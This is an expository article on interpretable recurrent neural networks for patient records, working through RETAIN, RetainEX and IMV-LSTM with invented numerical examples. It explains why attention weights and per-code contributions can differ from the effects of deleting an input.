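# Interpretable recurrent neural networks for patient records

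## Patient records as sequences, and how a recurrent network reads them

An electronic health record (EHR) stores a patient's diagnoses, drugs, procedures, measurements and notes with their dates. Researchers train models on these records to predict outcomes such as heart failure, death in hospital or readmission. One such model, the recurrent neural network, reads the record one step at a time and carries a vector of numbers forward as its memory. The numbers in that vector have no labels, so a doctor who sees a predicted risk of 40% cannot tell which events in the record produced it. Interpretable recurrent networks have equations that split the prediction into parts, one for each code, measurement or visit. Researchers also try to recover the same information from ordinary networks after training.

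### From a record to vectors

The example is an invented 67-year-old patient with three visits. A visit is one dated contact with a health service. Creatinine is a blood marker of kidney function, measured here in micromoles per litre.

| Visit | Codes | Creatinine |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March 2021, check-up | hypertension, lisinopril | 88 |
| 4 November 2022, hospital stay | atrial fibrillation, apixaban | 109 after 1.5 hours, 131 after 9.5 hours |
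| 18 November 2022, clinic | hypertension, echocardiogram | none |

A code is a standard label for a diagnosis, drug or procedure. Give each code a fixed place in a list, say hypertension, atrial fibrillation, diabetes, lisinopril, apixaban, echocardiogram, and each visit becomes a vector of ones and zeros:

$$x_1=(1,0,0,1,0,0),\quad x_2=(0,1,0,0,1,0),\quad x_3=(1,0,0,0,0,1)$$

*RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016), the best-known interpretable design in this field, uses this format with 615 groups of codes instead of six. The vectors contain no dates, so the three vectors here don't show that the first two visits were twenty months apart and the last two were two weeks apart.

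Laboratory values need another format because they are numbers and arrive at irregular times. One option is a grid with a row for each hour and a column for each variable, which leaves most cells empty. Another is a list of triplets of time, variable and value, which *HyMaTE* (Mottalib, Phan and Beheshti, 2025) uses. The two hospital results above would be (1.5 hours, creatinine, 109) and (9.5 hours, creatinine, 131). *Context Clues* (Wornow, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) writes the whole record as events of this kind, then sorts each numerical result into one of ten bands, so that "creatinine, ninth band" becomes one more code. The gaps and empty cells are also informative, since doctors order tests for a reason, and a later section covers them.

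### Two kinds of data

Most studies use either coded visits over years or measurements over hours. The heart failure data of Choi and colleagues consist of coded visits by 263,683 patients of the Californian provider Sutter Health, with about 54 visits each over eight years and only three codes per visit on average. The usual tasks with such data are to predict a new diagnosis or the codes of the next visit. Records are much longer when laboratory results and everything else are counted as separate events. The average patient in the data of Wornow and colleagues has 1,364 events, and for most patients the standard deviation of the gaps between events is between 115 days and 3.2 years.

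Intensive care records are sequences of measurements taken over time. In *Phenotyping of Clinical Time Series with LSTM Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lipton, Kale and Wetzel (2015) made an early attempt to infer diagnoses from the measurements of a children's intensive care unit. They noted that the measurements were sampled irregularly and that values were not missing at random. A typical task today is to predict from the first 48 hours of a stay whether the patient will die in hospital, stay more than a week, or be readmitted within a month.

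Most studies in this field use data from MIMIC, a family of public databases of hospital and intensive-care records from Boston. Researchers use it for both kinds of task, but it suits measurements better than visit histories. *MiGHT-EHR* (2026) reports that patients in the older version, MIMIC-III, have 1.27 visits on average, and only 16% have two or more. A study of which past visit mattered can therefore use only about one in six MIMIC-III patients. In MIMIC-IV, patients have 2.44 visits on average, and 45% have two or more.

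### The LSTM and the GRU

The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with two vectors of memory: a cell $c_t$, which it keeps to itself, and a hidden state $h_t$, which it passes on. At each step $t$ it takes the new input $x_t$ and the previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$ and computes

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + R_f h_{t-1} + b_f)\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + R_i h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
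o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + R_o h_{t-1} + b_o)\\
\tilde c_t &= \tanh(W_c x_t + R_c h_{t-1} + b_c)\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

Training sets the matrices $W$ and $R$ and the vectors $b$. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, $\tanh$ squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The first three lines are the gates, which *A comparison of LSTM and GRU networks for learning symbolic sequences* (2021) describes much as follows:

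- The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell survives.
- The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate $\tilde c_t$ enters the cell.
- The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell shows in the hidden state.

If one entry of the cell state is 2, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.5 and the candidate is −1, the new entry is 0.9 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.3.

The GRU (gated recurrent unit) does a similar job with two gates and no separate cell. In the form that *Backpropagation Algorithms and Reservoir Computing in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) gives, an update gate $z_t$ and a reset gate $r_t$ have the same shape as the LSTM's gates, and

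$$\tilde h_t = \tanh(W_h x_t + R_h (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b_h),\qquad h_t = h_{t-1} + z_t \odot (\tilde h_t - h_{t-1})$$

The new state of a gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a weighted average of its old state, with weight $1-z_t$, and a candidate state, with weight $z_t$. When the reset gate is near zero, the unit computes the candidate as if the current input were the first in the sequence. The GRU has no output gate, so it exposes its whole state at every step (*Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, 2014).

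After the last visit $T$, an ordinary network turns the hidden state into a single score, $w^\top h_T + b$. For a yes-or-no outcome, this score is the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. A log-odds of 0 means 50%, −2 means 12% and +2 means 88%. Explanations in this field mostly use the log-odds scale because separate contributions to the score can be added on it. They can't be added as probabilities, because one extra unit of log-odds moves one patient from 50% to 73% but another from 88% to only 95%.

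Researchers mostly evaluate the predictions by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Accuracy is misleading when the outcome is rare. In *PyHealth 2.0*, which describes a software toolkit for clinical models, Wu, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained six networks on MIMIC-III to predict death. Five reached the same accuracy, 89.67%, by predicting that every patient would survive, and their AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.58.

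### Why the final state is unreadable

At first sight the LSTM seems to keep its inputs apart. Start from an empty cell, write out the cell after three visits, and there is one term for each:

$$c_3 = f_3\odot f_2\odot i_1\odot\tilde c_1 \;+\; f_3\odot i_2\odot\tilde c_2 \;+\; i_3\odot\tilde c_3$$

But the factors in a term can depend on several visits. The second term contains $i_2$ and $\tilde c_2$, which depend on the first visit through $h_1$, and $f_3$, which depends on all three. The clinic visit that followed the hospital stay therefore partly determines how much of the stay remains in memory. Codes within one visit also mix, because the network adds up their weights before it applies $\tanh$. Two codes that would each push a candidate entry from 0 to 0.76 alone push it to 0.96 together, and the network has no rule for dividing the 0.96 between them.

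No single entry of the hidden state represents hypertension or creatinine. Recurrent networks "blindly blend" all variables into the hidden state (Guo, Lin and Antulov-Fantulin, 2019, *Exploring Interpretable LSTM Neural Networks over Multi-Variable Data*), so the contributions of single variables cannot be recovered from the hidden states alone.

Attention looks like a way out. It came into use in machine translation, where a network that kept only its final state tended to lose the early words of a sentence. Instead of that final state, as Shickel and Rashidi (2020), in *Sequential Interpretability*, explain, the model uses a weighted sum of all the hidden states:

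$$\alpha_t=\frac{\exp(w_\alpha^\top h_t)}{\sum_k \exp(w_\alpha^\top h_k)},\qquad h=\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

The attention weights $\alpha_t$ are positive and sum to one, but they can't be read simply as shares of importance because they apply to hidden states. A large weight on step 3 is a weight on $h_3$, which already contains information from visits 1 and 2. For this reason, Guo and colleagues call such weights biased as measures of a variable's importance. *Techniques for visualizing LSTMs applied to electrocardiograms* (van der Westhuizen and Lasenby, 2018) adds that the weights give no insight into how the attention layer produced them.

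### Attention weight, contribution and deletion effect

Suppose a designer removes the mixing, so that each visit $j$ has a score $s_j$ that depends on that visit alone. Even then three different quantities compete for the word "importance". Let the log-odds of heart failure be $-2+\sum_j \alpha_j s_j$, and let the model give the invented patient these values:

| Visit | Attention weight | Score | Contribution | Change in log-odds when the visit is deleted |
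|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check-up | 0.50 | 0.4 | +0.20 | +1.20 |
| Hospital stay | 0.30 | 4.0 | +1.20 | −1.03 |
| Clinic | 0.20 | 1.0 | +0.20 | +0.15 |

A visit's attention weight is its share in the weighted sum, and the check-up has the largest weight. A visit's contribution is the part of the log-odds that the model's equations assign to it, here weight times score. The hospital stay has by far the largest contribution. The contributions add up to give the log-odds, −2 + 0.20 + 1.20 + 0.20 = −0.40, which is a risk of 40%.

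The deletion effect is the change in the prediction after removing the visit and rerunning the whole model. Without the check-up, the two remaining weights must sum to one, so they rise from 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.60 and 0.40. The log-odds becomes −2 + 2.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, a risk of 69%. The check-up made a small positive contribution, but its presence lowered the prediction because it took up half of the attention. Its contribution correctly measures what it added to the original log-odds, but has the wrong sign for predicting what the model would do without it.

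The example was constructed to make the gap large, but a gap can occur in any real network, because a contribution treats the weights as constants when they depend on the inputs. Choi and colleagues state explicitly that they hold the attention values fixed when defining RETAIN's contributions.

Deleting an input requires deciding what value represents its absence. A code can be deleted by changing its one to a zero, but setting creatinine to zero records an impossible measurement rather than a missing one. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby tried replacing deleted stretches of a signal with 0, 0.5 and the average, and concluded that the right choice depends on the task. The effect of a deletion also describes only the model. Even if the predicted risk falls when atrial fibrillation is deleted from the record, treating the atrial fibrillation may not lower the patient's risk.

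An explanation is faithful to the degree that it names the inputs the model actually uses. It can look sensible without being faithful. A cardiologist would approve of an explanation that listed a hospital stay first, even if the model had ignored the stay. When a separate method computes a score for each of a trained model's inputs, the score is usually called an attribution, and the same test of faithfulness applies to it.

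### Recurrent networks beside newer models

Recurrent networks are no longer the most accurate models when trained on very large datasets. Transformers, which have no recurrence and use attention to connect every event to every other, are now used for most large-scale work, usually after pretraining on millions of unlabelled records. In *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records*, Du, Adamek and colleagues (2026) pretrained a transformer on about half of a 75-million-patient dataset and compared it with RETAIN on EHRSHOT, a public benchmark from Stanford. For predicting admission to intensive care, RETAIN had an AUC of 0.65, against 0.80 for their model and 0.84 for an earlier pretrained transformer. The gap reflects differences in both architecture and training data, since RETAIN was trained only on the benchmark's own 6,739 patients.

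State-space models are more similar to recurrent networks than transformers are. They also carry a state forward step by step, but update it linearly. Their computation grows in proportion to the length of the record, while a transformer's grows with the square of the length. On EHRSHOT, Wornow and colleagues got a mean AUC of 0.807 from Mamba, a state-space model, using codes from up to 16,000 events, compared with 0.777 for the best earlier transformer. In tests by Mottalib and colleagues, a hybrid of Mamba and transformer layers reached 0.907 for predicting deaths in MIMIC-IV, compared with 0.881 for a pure Mamba model and 0.852 for a transformer.

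Without pretraining, the order can reverse. Wu and colleagues trained a range of models on MIMIC-IV with default settings. For predicting death, the plain recurrent network had an AUC of 0.748, the transformer 0.711 and the same Mamba design 0.622. But on drug recommendation, the Mamba model came first and the recurrent network fifth of seven. The Mamba design's AUC of 0.881 in another study is a good reason not to compare AUCs across papers.

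Results for small models on short signals are similarly mixed. Tong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Renaissance of RNNs in Streaming Clinical Time Series*, found a GRU slightly better than a small transformer at predicting a racing heart in the next ten seconds (0.917 against 0.895), but worse at forecasting heart rate. In *Deep Kernel Learning for Stratifying Glaucoma Trajectories* (2026), GRUs and transformers both beat LSTMs, though the search for good settings was also much wider for them than for the LSTMs. As recently as November 2026, Nissen, Li and colleagues, in *ATLAS*, trained tiny GRUs and an equally tiny transformer to predict the survival of synthetic patients.

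Logistic regression, an older method, may be the more serious challenge to interpretable designs. Du and colleagues also ran three asthma tasks with about 20,000 to 50,000 training patients each. RETAIN performed about as well as logistic regression on one (0.593 against 0.594) and worse on the other two. A logistic regression on counts of codes also shows how much each code contributes to a prediction, without any special architecture.

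## What RETAIN's equations guarantee about visits and codes

In a logistic regression on counts of codes, hypertension has the same weight in every patient's record. RETAIN (short for reverse time attention) also ends in a weighted sum of codes, but two recurrent networks compute the weights separately for each record. Choi and colleagues used recurrence only to compute these weights, not the vectors they multiply. As a result, the contributions of all the codes, plus a constant, exactly equal the log-odds. Subtracting one code's contribution doesn't necessarily give the model's prediction without that code, because removing it can also change the weights on the remaining codes.

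### From codes to log-odds

Take a record of $T$ visits, with $x_j$ the vector of ones and zeros for visit $j$. RETAIN first multiplies it by a learned matrix $E$:

$$v_j = E x_j$$

The product $v_j$ is the visit's embedding, a list of $m$ numbers (128 in the heart failure model). Each code has its own column in $E$, and a visit's embedding is the sum of its codes' columns. The embedding of the invented patient's hospital stay is the atrial fibrillation column plus the apixaban column.

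A recurrent network then reads the embeddings backwards, from the last visit to the first. From its hidden state $g_j$ at each visit it computes a score, and a softmax, the formula that ordinary attention also uses, turns the scores into visit weights that are positive and sum to one:

$$e_j = w_\alpha^\top g_j + b_\alpha,\qquad (\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_T)=\mathrm{softmax}(e_1,\dots,e_T)$$

Another recurrent network, with hidden states $h_j$, reads the same embeddings backwards and produces a vector of weights for each visit, one weight per coordinate of the embedding:

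$$\beta_j=\tanh(W_\beta h_j+b_\beta)$$

Since $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, a vector weight can shrink a coordinate, switch it off or reverse its sign. Finally the model adds up the visits and applies a last set of weights $w$ and a constant $b$:

$$c=\sum_{j=1}^{T}\alpha_j\,\beta_j\odot v_j,\qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p}=w^\top c+b$$

In RETAIN, the attention weight for visit 3 multiplies $v_3$, which contains only the codes of visit 3, whereas ordinary attention applies its weights to hidden states.

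Choi and colleagues compare the backward reading to a doctor who starts with the latest visit. They also give a computational reason, which is that a model may have to predict after every visit. If the network read forwards, its hidden state at visit 1 would be the same however many visits followed, so $e_1$ and $\beta_1$ would never change. When it reads backwards, each new visit changes the states at all the earlier ones, so $e_j$ and $\beta_j$ depend on visit $j$ and the visits after it, but not on the visits before it. The softmax makes each $\alpha_j$ depend on the whole record.

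### Splitting the log-odds between codes

Write $E_k$ for the column of code $k$, and $x_{j,k}$ for the entry that is 1 if visit $j$ contains the code. Because $v_j$ is a sum of columns, the log-odds is a sum too:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=b+\sum_{j}\sum_{k}\omega_{j,k},\qquad \omega_{j,k}=\alpha_j\,w^\top(\beta_j\odot E_k)\,x_{j,k}$$

The term $\omega_{j,k}$ is the contribution of code $k$ at visit $j$. Suppose the embedding has two coordinates, with the column (2, 1) for atrial fibrillation and (0, 1) for apixaban. Let the hospital stay have a visit weight of 0.5 and vector weights of (0.6, −0.4), and let both entries of $w$ be 1. Atrial fibrillation then contributes 0.5 × (1.2 − 0.4) = +0.4 and apixaban contributes 0.5 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.2, so the visit contributes +0.2 in total.

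For a measurement, $x_{j,k}$ is the measured value, so its contribution depends on which value the scale treats as zero. A creatinine of 88 contributes something in raw units, but nothing if the researchers rescaled the data so that 88 became 0.

The identity holds for every record and any parameter values, even for an untrained RETAIN model with random weights, so the fact that contributions add up is no evidence that the model has learned anything sensible. When the model predicts many labels at once with a softmax, the contributions add up to a label's score before the softmax, and a code that raises every label's score equally changes no probability.

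The split between codes depends on the embedding being linear. In *PredictPTB*, a model of preterm birth, AlSaad, Malluhi and Boughorbel (2022) pass each visit's embedding through a nonlinear function but keep the linear formula for the contributions. One function they mention, the rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero. If a visit has two codes with one-coordinate columns of −2 and 1, their sum is −1 and the embedding becomes 0, so the visit adds nothing to the score. The linear formula would still give the codes contributions in the ratio −2 to 1, and their sum would not be zero.

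The small feedforward network that Choi and colleagues suggest as an interpretable alternative embedding would be only partly interpretable. A reader could still compute each visit's contribution exactly, as $\alpha_j w^\top(\beta_j\odot v_j)$, but could no longer divide it exactly between the codes.

### What happens when a code is missing

The contribution formula holds $\alpha$ and $\beta$ constant, but both come from networks that read the codes, so a missing code changes them.

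Consider a record with two visits and one code in each. The embeddings have a single coordinate, 2 for the first visit and 1 for the second, and the visit weights are 0.25 and 0.75. To keep the arithmetic short, let $\beta_j$ times $w$ be 1 throughout and let $b$ be 0. The contributions are 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 and 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, and the log-odds is 1.25. Now remove the first code and run the model again:

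| Record | Weight × embedding, visit 1 | Weight × embedding, visit 2 | Log-odds | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 × 2 | 0.75 × 1 | 1.25 | |
| First code removed, empty visit kept | 0.10 × 0 | 0.90 × 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| First visit removed altogether | | 1.00 × 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The code contributed 0.5, but deleting it lowers the log-odds by only 0.35, because the visit weights shift to 0.1 and 0.9 and the remaining code counts for more. In a two-visit record, the last visit's score and vector weights can't change, since both networks read that visit first. The whole shift comes from the first visit's score $e_1$, which drops when its code is removed. If the entire visit is removed, the remaining visit gets all the weight and the log-odds falls by 0.25. The effect of deleting the code therefore depends on whether the empty visit stays in the record.

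In general, if a minus sign marks the values after code $k$ has gone from visit $j$, the fall in log-odds is

$$\omega_{j,k}+\sum_{(l,n)\neq(j,k)}\left(\omega_{l,n}-\omega^{-}_{l,n}\right)$$

RETAIN's formula gives the first term. The sum contains the changes in all the other contributions, and nothing in the equations keeps it small. In the example, the sum is 0.75 − 0.90 = −0.15.

This matters most for codes with a contribution near zero. Such a code may still feed both recurrent networks and alter the weights of other visits, so a reader can't conclude from $\omega_{j,k}=0$ that the model ignored it. The one exception is a code whose whole column in $E$ is zero. It reaches neither the networks nor the sum, so removing it from a visit changes nothing.

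### Why the visit weight misleads on its own

Choi and colleagues recommend finding the important visits by looking for the largest $\alpha_j$, which they call straightforward. But $\alpha_j$ is always positive, so it can't show whether a visit raised or lowered the risk. It can't show the size of the effect either, because $\beta_j$ may shrink the embedding to almost nothing. If apixaban's column in the earlier example were (0, 3), apixaban would contribute −0.6 and atrial fibrillation +0.4. The visit would then lower the log-odds by 0.2, even though its weight would still be 0.5.

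The vector weights can't be interpreted on their own either. They belong to coordinates of the embedding, although AlSaad and colleagues call them code-level weights. The heart failure model had 128 coordinates and 615 groups of codes, and all the codes in a visit share one $\beta_j$. Interpreting a code requires the full product, which includes $w$ and the code's own column of the embedding matrix.

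There is a further problem with reading $\alpha$ alone, which one of the anonymous reviewers raised in 2016 about the version that Choi and colleagues had submitted to NIPS, a machine learning conference. Multiply $\alpha$ by a constant and divide $\beta$ by the same constant, and the output stays the same. In the published equations the softmax rules out a single constant for all visits, since the visit weights must sum to one. It doesn't rule out a different constant for each visit. Compare two versions of the weights for a record with two visits and one coordinate:

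| | Visit weights | Vector weights | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.15 |
| Version B | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.20, 0.15 |

Every contribution and every prediction is identical in the two versions, yet judging by the visit weights, the second visit looks three times as important in version A and a quarter as important in version B. Training produces one version, but apart from a mild penalty on large weights, nothing in the training favors that version over the other. The contributions don't have this problem because they contain only the product. The sum of the contributions of a visit's codes is therefore a better basis for ranking visits than the visit weights.

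AlSaad and colleagues drew a related conclusion and dropped $\alpha$ as redundant. Predicting one month before delivery, their model had an AUC of 0.822, compared with 0.795 for RETAIN. The difference can't be attributed to dropping $\alpha$ alone, because they also switched to networks that read in both directions and made the embedding nonlinear. Even without $\alpha$, a code's contribution isn't the amount the prediction would change if the code were deleted, since $\beta$ still depends on the other codes.

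### The heart failure study of 2016

Choi and colleagues tested the design on 3,884 primary care patients newly diagnosed with heart failure and 28,903 controls. The inputs were the codes from the 18 months before an index date, which was the date of diagnosis for each patient with heart failure and the same date for that patient's matched controls.

| Model | Input | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | counts of codes | 0.7900 |
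| Feedforward network | counts of codes | 0.8256 |
| Recurrent network with ordinary attention | sequence of visits | 0.8624 |
| RETAIN | sequence of visits | 0.8705 |
| Plain recurrent network (two-layer GRU) | sequence of visits | 0.8706 |
| Recurrent network with backward visit weights only | sequence of visits | 0.8717 |

The standard deviations for the sequence models are about 0.008, so RETAIN is about as accurate as the plain network on this task, even with its readable form. It took longer to train because it needed about 30 passes through the data, compared with about 10 for the plain network, at a similar time per pass.

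Part of the lead over logistic regression comes from combining codes nonlinearly, since the feedforward network closed almost half of the gap using the same counts of codes. Choi and colleagues attribute the lead to the order of events, but the counts leave order out, so it cannot explain the part that the feedforward network closed.

In a second task, Choi and colleagues predicted the diagnoses at the next visit, and the plain network did slightly better than RETAIN. Its five most likely diagnoses included 55.2% of those the doctors recorded, compared with 54.3% for RETAIN, 50.7% for the feedforward network on counts, and 43.2% for logistic regression. Choi and colleagues suggest that this task depends more on how often a disease appears than on the order of the visits.

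These figures are mainly of historical interest. *Neural-signature methods for structured EHR prediction*, a later comparison of methods for structured records, reports AUCs of 0.769, 0.822 and 0.951 for RETAIN on heart failure from other studies. It warns that these are difficult to compare because the populations and inputs differ.

The evidence for RETAIN's explanations was a single patient from the test set, who had ten visits over 350 days and was diagnosed with heart failure on day 354. The early visits were for skin complaints, and the later ones recorded an irregular heartbeat, valve disease and narrowed coronary arteries. RETAIN predicted a 24.7% risk of heart failure, compared with a rate of 12% among people in the study. The recent heart codes contributed a lot to this prediction, and the early skin codes contributed little.

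Choi and colleagues then reversed the order of the visits, so that the heart disease came first and the skin complaints last. The risk fell to 9.1%, a drop of 1.2 in log-odds, and the heart codes' contributions shrank but stayed positive. This shows that RETAIN's output depends on visit order, whereas a logistic regression on code counts would give both records the same risk. Nobody can say whether 9.1% is correct, because the reversed record doesn't belong to a real patient.

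They also added two kinds of drug for irregular heartbeat to the record from day 219 onwards. The risk fell from 24.7% to 21.7% (0.17 in log-odds). The drugs had negative contributions, and at the last visit the contributions of the valve disease and the irregular heartbeat shrank. This shrinkage is the shift in weights from the worked example, now in a real record, and it is not part of the drugs' own contributions.

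Choi and colleagues take the lower risk as a sign that proper medication can help the patient. The model can't support this, because records that include a drug differ from those that don't in many other ways.

### What the reviewers objected to

NIPS published the five reviews of the submitted version. The final paper may include changes made in response, so some of the objections may no longer apply.

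One reviewer doubted the assumption that recent events matter most, noting that the risk of diabetes complications often depends on how long ago the disease began. The final paper still includes the claim that reading visits in reverse order makes recent ones likely to get more attention, but doesn't test it. Other papers have repeated the claim, including *Developing deep learning-based strategies to predict the risk of hepatocellular carcinoma*, which used RETAIN to predict liver cancer.

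But nothing in the equations favours recent visits. The softmax applies to learned scores, and a network that reads backwards can learn to give the oldest visit the highest score. AlSaad and colleagues describe a case in which RETAIN gave high contributions to visits between August 2013 and December 2014 for a delivery in early 2016. The objection therefore applies more to the motivation for the design than to the design itself. The diabetes example does show a real limitation, because the tested model had no dates. Its inputs could show that a diabetes code first appeared twelve visits ago, but not whether that was two months or a year ago. They also left out everything from before the 18-month window, so they couldn't show an older onset. In an appendix, Choi and colleagues describe a method for adding timestamps.

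The sharpest criticism concerned the cohort. The 18-month window ends at the diagnosis, so preparing a new patient's data the same way would require knowing the date of a diagnosis that hasn't happened yet. For controls, the index date is taken from another patient. This can improve a model's results if visits and tests cluster in the days before a diagnosis, as they may well do. The example patient's last visit was four days before diagnosis. The reviewer asked for a prediction at every visit instead, but the published heart failure study doesn't provide it.

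In a companion study with the same numbers of patients and controls, *Using recurrent neural network models for early detection of heart failure onset*, Choi, Schuetz and colleagues (2017) got an AUC of 0.777 from a 12-month window and 0.883 from an 18-month window. According to *Effectiveness of LSTMs in Predicting Congestive Heart Failure Onset* (2019), the 12-month window ended six months before the diagnosis. If the 18-month window ran up to the diagnosis, as the window did in the RETAIN study, much of the difference may come from the final six months. With the 12-month window, the recurrent network's lead over logistic regression was also only 0.03, compared with 0.08 in the RETAIN study.

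A related suspicion was that the inputs included codes from after the diagnosis, so that the model was predicting heart failure from heart failure codes. The final paper mostly rules this out, because it takes codes only from before the index date, and the "HF-related codes" in the example are for other heart conditions. However, Choi and colleagues required three visits with heart failure codes within a year, and when the first two such codes were more than a year apart, they started counting from the second. The inputs could therefore still include an isolated heart failure code from 12 to 18 months before the official diagnosis.

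The remaining objections stand. Logistic regression received only counts, although there are standard ways to give it information about time, such as separate counts for recent and older visits. A reviewer asked how the method would identify interactions between variables, which the paper doesn't explain. An interaction changes the coefficients, but the list of contributions doesn't show which code changed them. Another reviewer asked why some skin codes had more negative contributions in recent visits. A larger visit weight would be enough to cause this, since it magnifies negative contributions as well as positive ones, but the final text doesn't discuss it.

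Two reviewers complained that the case for interpretability was anecdotal, and one of them asked for data with a known right answer and a test with human readers. The final paper has neither. It proves that the contributions are additive, but illustrates their usefulness with only one patient, chosen by the people who built the model.

### What RetainEX changed

Two years later, Kwon, Choi and colleagues (2018), in *RetainVis*, a visual tool for exploring patient records, modified the equations and called the new model RetainEX. It has two embedding matrices, $A$ and $B$, where RETAIN has one. The embedding $Ax_t$, together with three numbers computed from the time since the previous visit, goes into two recurrent networks that read the record in both directions. These produce the weights $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$, the latter without the $\tanh$. The other embedding, $Bx_t$, goes into the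 weighted sum:

$$s=\sum_t \alpha_t\,w^\top(\beta_t\odot Bx_t),\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},\qquad \omega_{t,k}=\alpha_t\,w^\top(\beta_t\odot B_k)\,x_{t,k}$$

The contributions again add up exactly to the log-odds, but there is no constant this time, which makes them harder to interpret. A record with no codes gets a log-odds of 0, or a risk of 50%. In the training data one patient in eleven had the outcome, which is a log-odds of −2.3, so the contributions of a patient at average risk have to add up to −2.3. An ordinary code may have a negative contribution only because the contributions have to account for this base rate, so a negative contribution isn't in itself evidence that a code is protective.

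RetainEX's separate matrices also allow a code's contribution to differ more from the effect of deleting it. A code with an all-zero column has no influence anywhere in RETAIN, but a code whose column in $B$ is all zeros, and which therefore contributes nothing in any record, can still strongly affect the weights of every visit through its column in $A$.

Kwon and colleagues wanted the separation so that a doctor who disagreed with a contribution could raise or lower it without changing the attention weights. The software does this with 10 to 20 small training steps that change only $B$. Since all patients share $B$, correcting a contribution for one patient affects the others. After corrections to one or two patients, the mean predicted risk in a test set rose from 0.812 to 0.814. Kwon and colleagues count this as an improvement in performance, but a higher average risk is not necessarily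 more accurate.

Kwon and colleagues compared the models on Korean insurance records, with 5,730 heart failure patients and ten controls for each. RETAIN had an AUC of 0.905 and a plain GRU 0.906, so the two tied as they had in 2016 on different data. RetainEX reached 0.954, and 0.946 without the time information. They attribute the gain that remains without time information to the second embedding matrix, but that version also read the records in both directions, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

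The cohort was better than the one the reviewers had criticised. Everyone's inputs came from the first half of the year and the diagnoses from the second half, so the end of the window no longer depended on the date of the diagnosis. The controls also had similar numbers of visits.

RetainEX users can see deletion effects as well as contributions. When a user removes a code or moves a visit to another date, the software reruns the whole model on the edited record, so the new risk reflects the change in the weights.

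## Networks that keep a separate memory for each variable

RETAIN's recurrent networks are as hard to interpret as any others, and a reader can separate only the terms of the weighted sum that follows them. Another approach divides the hidden state itself, giving each variable, such as creatinine or heart rate, its own part. This suits measurements better than codes, because an intensive care dataset may have 40 variables, while a coded record may have many hundreds of codes.

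### IMV-LSTM and its two kinds of gates

Guo and colleagues replaced the LSTM's hidden vector with a matrix. In their IMV-LSTM (interpretable multi-variable LSTM), each variable $n$ has its own row of numbers, $h_t^n$. The candidate for a row depends only on the variable's new value and the row's own previous state:

$$\tilde c_t^n=\tanh(W^n x_t^n+R^n h_{t-1}^n+b^n)$$

Gates then scale the row's old cell and the candidate, as in an ordinary LSTM. The model has two versions, which differ in the inputs to their gates. In IMV-Tensor, the gates for creatinine take only creatinine and its row as input, so the model amounts to a set of parallel LSTMs, one per variable. In IMV-Full, every gate takes all the variables and all the rows as input.

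The choice greatly affects the model's size. With 10 variables and 20 numbers per row, Guo and colleagues' formulas give 168,800 parameters for a standard LSTM layer, 131,000 for IMV-Full and 17,600 for IMV-Tensor.

Each row of the memory holds information from only one variable in IMV-Tensor, but not in IMV-Full. Guo and colleagues write that each row "encapsulates information exclusively from a certain variable", and argue that this is true of both versions because gates only scale what is already in a row. In IMV-Full, however, the amount of scaling carries information about the other variables. Suppose an entry in the creatinine row is 1.0 and the new creatinine value produces a candidate of −0.8. If a normal heart rate sets the forget gate to 0.9 and the input gate to 0.5, the new entry is 0.9 − 0.4 = +0.5. If a fast heart rate sets them to 0.2 and 0.9, it is 0.2 − 0.72 = −0.52. The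 sign of the new entry therefore depends on heart rate, even though the creatinine values are the same.

MV-LSTM, the forerunner of this model, has the same problem. In *An Interpretable LSTM Neural Network for Autoregressive Exogenous Model*, Guo, Lin and Lu (2018) also describe its states as holding one variable "exclusively", but they deliberately let all inputs into the gates to use correlations between variables. MV-LSTM has no version with separate gates.

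### From separate memories to one prediction

After the last time point $T$, IMV-LSTM first applies ordinary attention to each variable's states separately. The weighted sum of the states, $g^n=\sum_t\alpha_t^n h_t^n$, summarises that variable's history. A further network turns the summary $g^n$ and the last state $h_T^n$ into a separate forecast $m_n$ for each variable. The model also computes a score for each variable from the same two vectors, and a softmax over the variables turns the scores into mixture weights $\pi_n$. The final forecast is

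$$\hat y=\sum_n \pi_n m_n$$

The products $\pi_n m_n$ add up to the forecast, but each one can depend on the other variables, even in IMV-Tensor. Suppose creatinine's forecast is 3 and heart rate's is 1, with weights of 0.5 each, so that $\hat y=2$. If a change in heart rate raises its weight to 0.8 but leaves its forecast at 1, creatinine's weight drops to 0.2 and its product falls from 1.5 to 0.6, although creatinine hasn't changed. The same shift in weights makes an input's contribution in RETAIN differ from the effect of deleting it.

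Guo and colleagues forecast numbers with a probability mixture, in which a hidden variable picks the input that generates the next value. Applied to a yes-or-no outcome, this mixture would average probabilities instead of log-odds. If creatinine alone predicts a risk of 60%, heart rate alone predicts 4%, and both have weight 0.5, the overall risk is 32%. Heart rate's part of that risk is +2 percentage points, even though the risk would be 60% without heart rate, because no variable in such a mixture can have a negative part.

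In IMV-Tensor, separate rows keep the variables from mixing, but as in ordinary attention, a weight on one time point still applies to a state that already contains earlier values.

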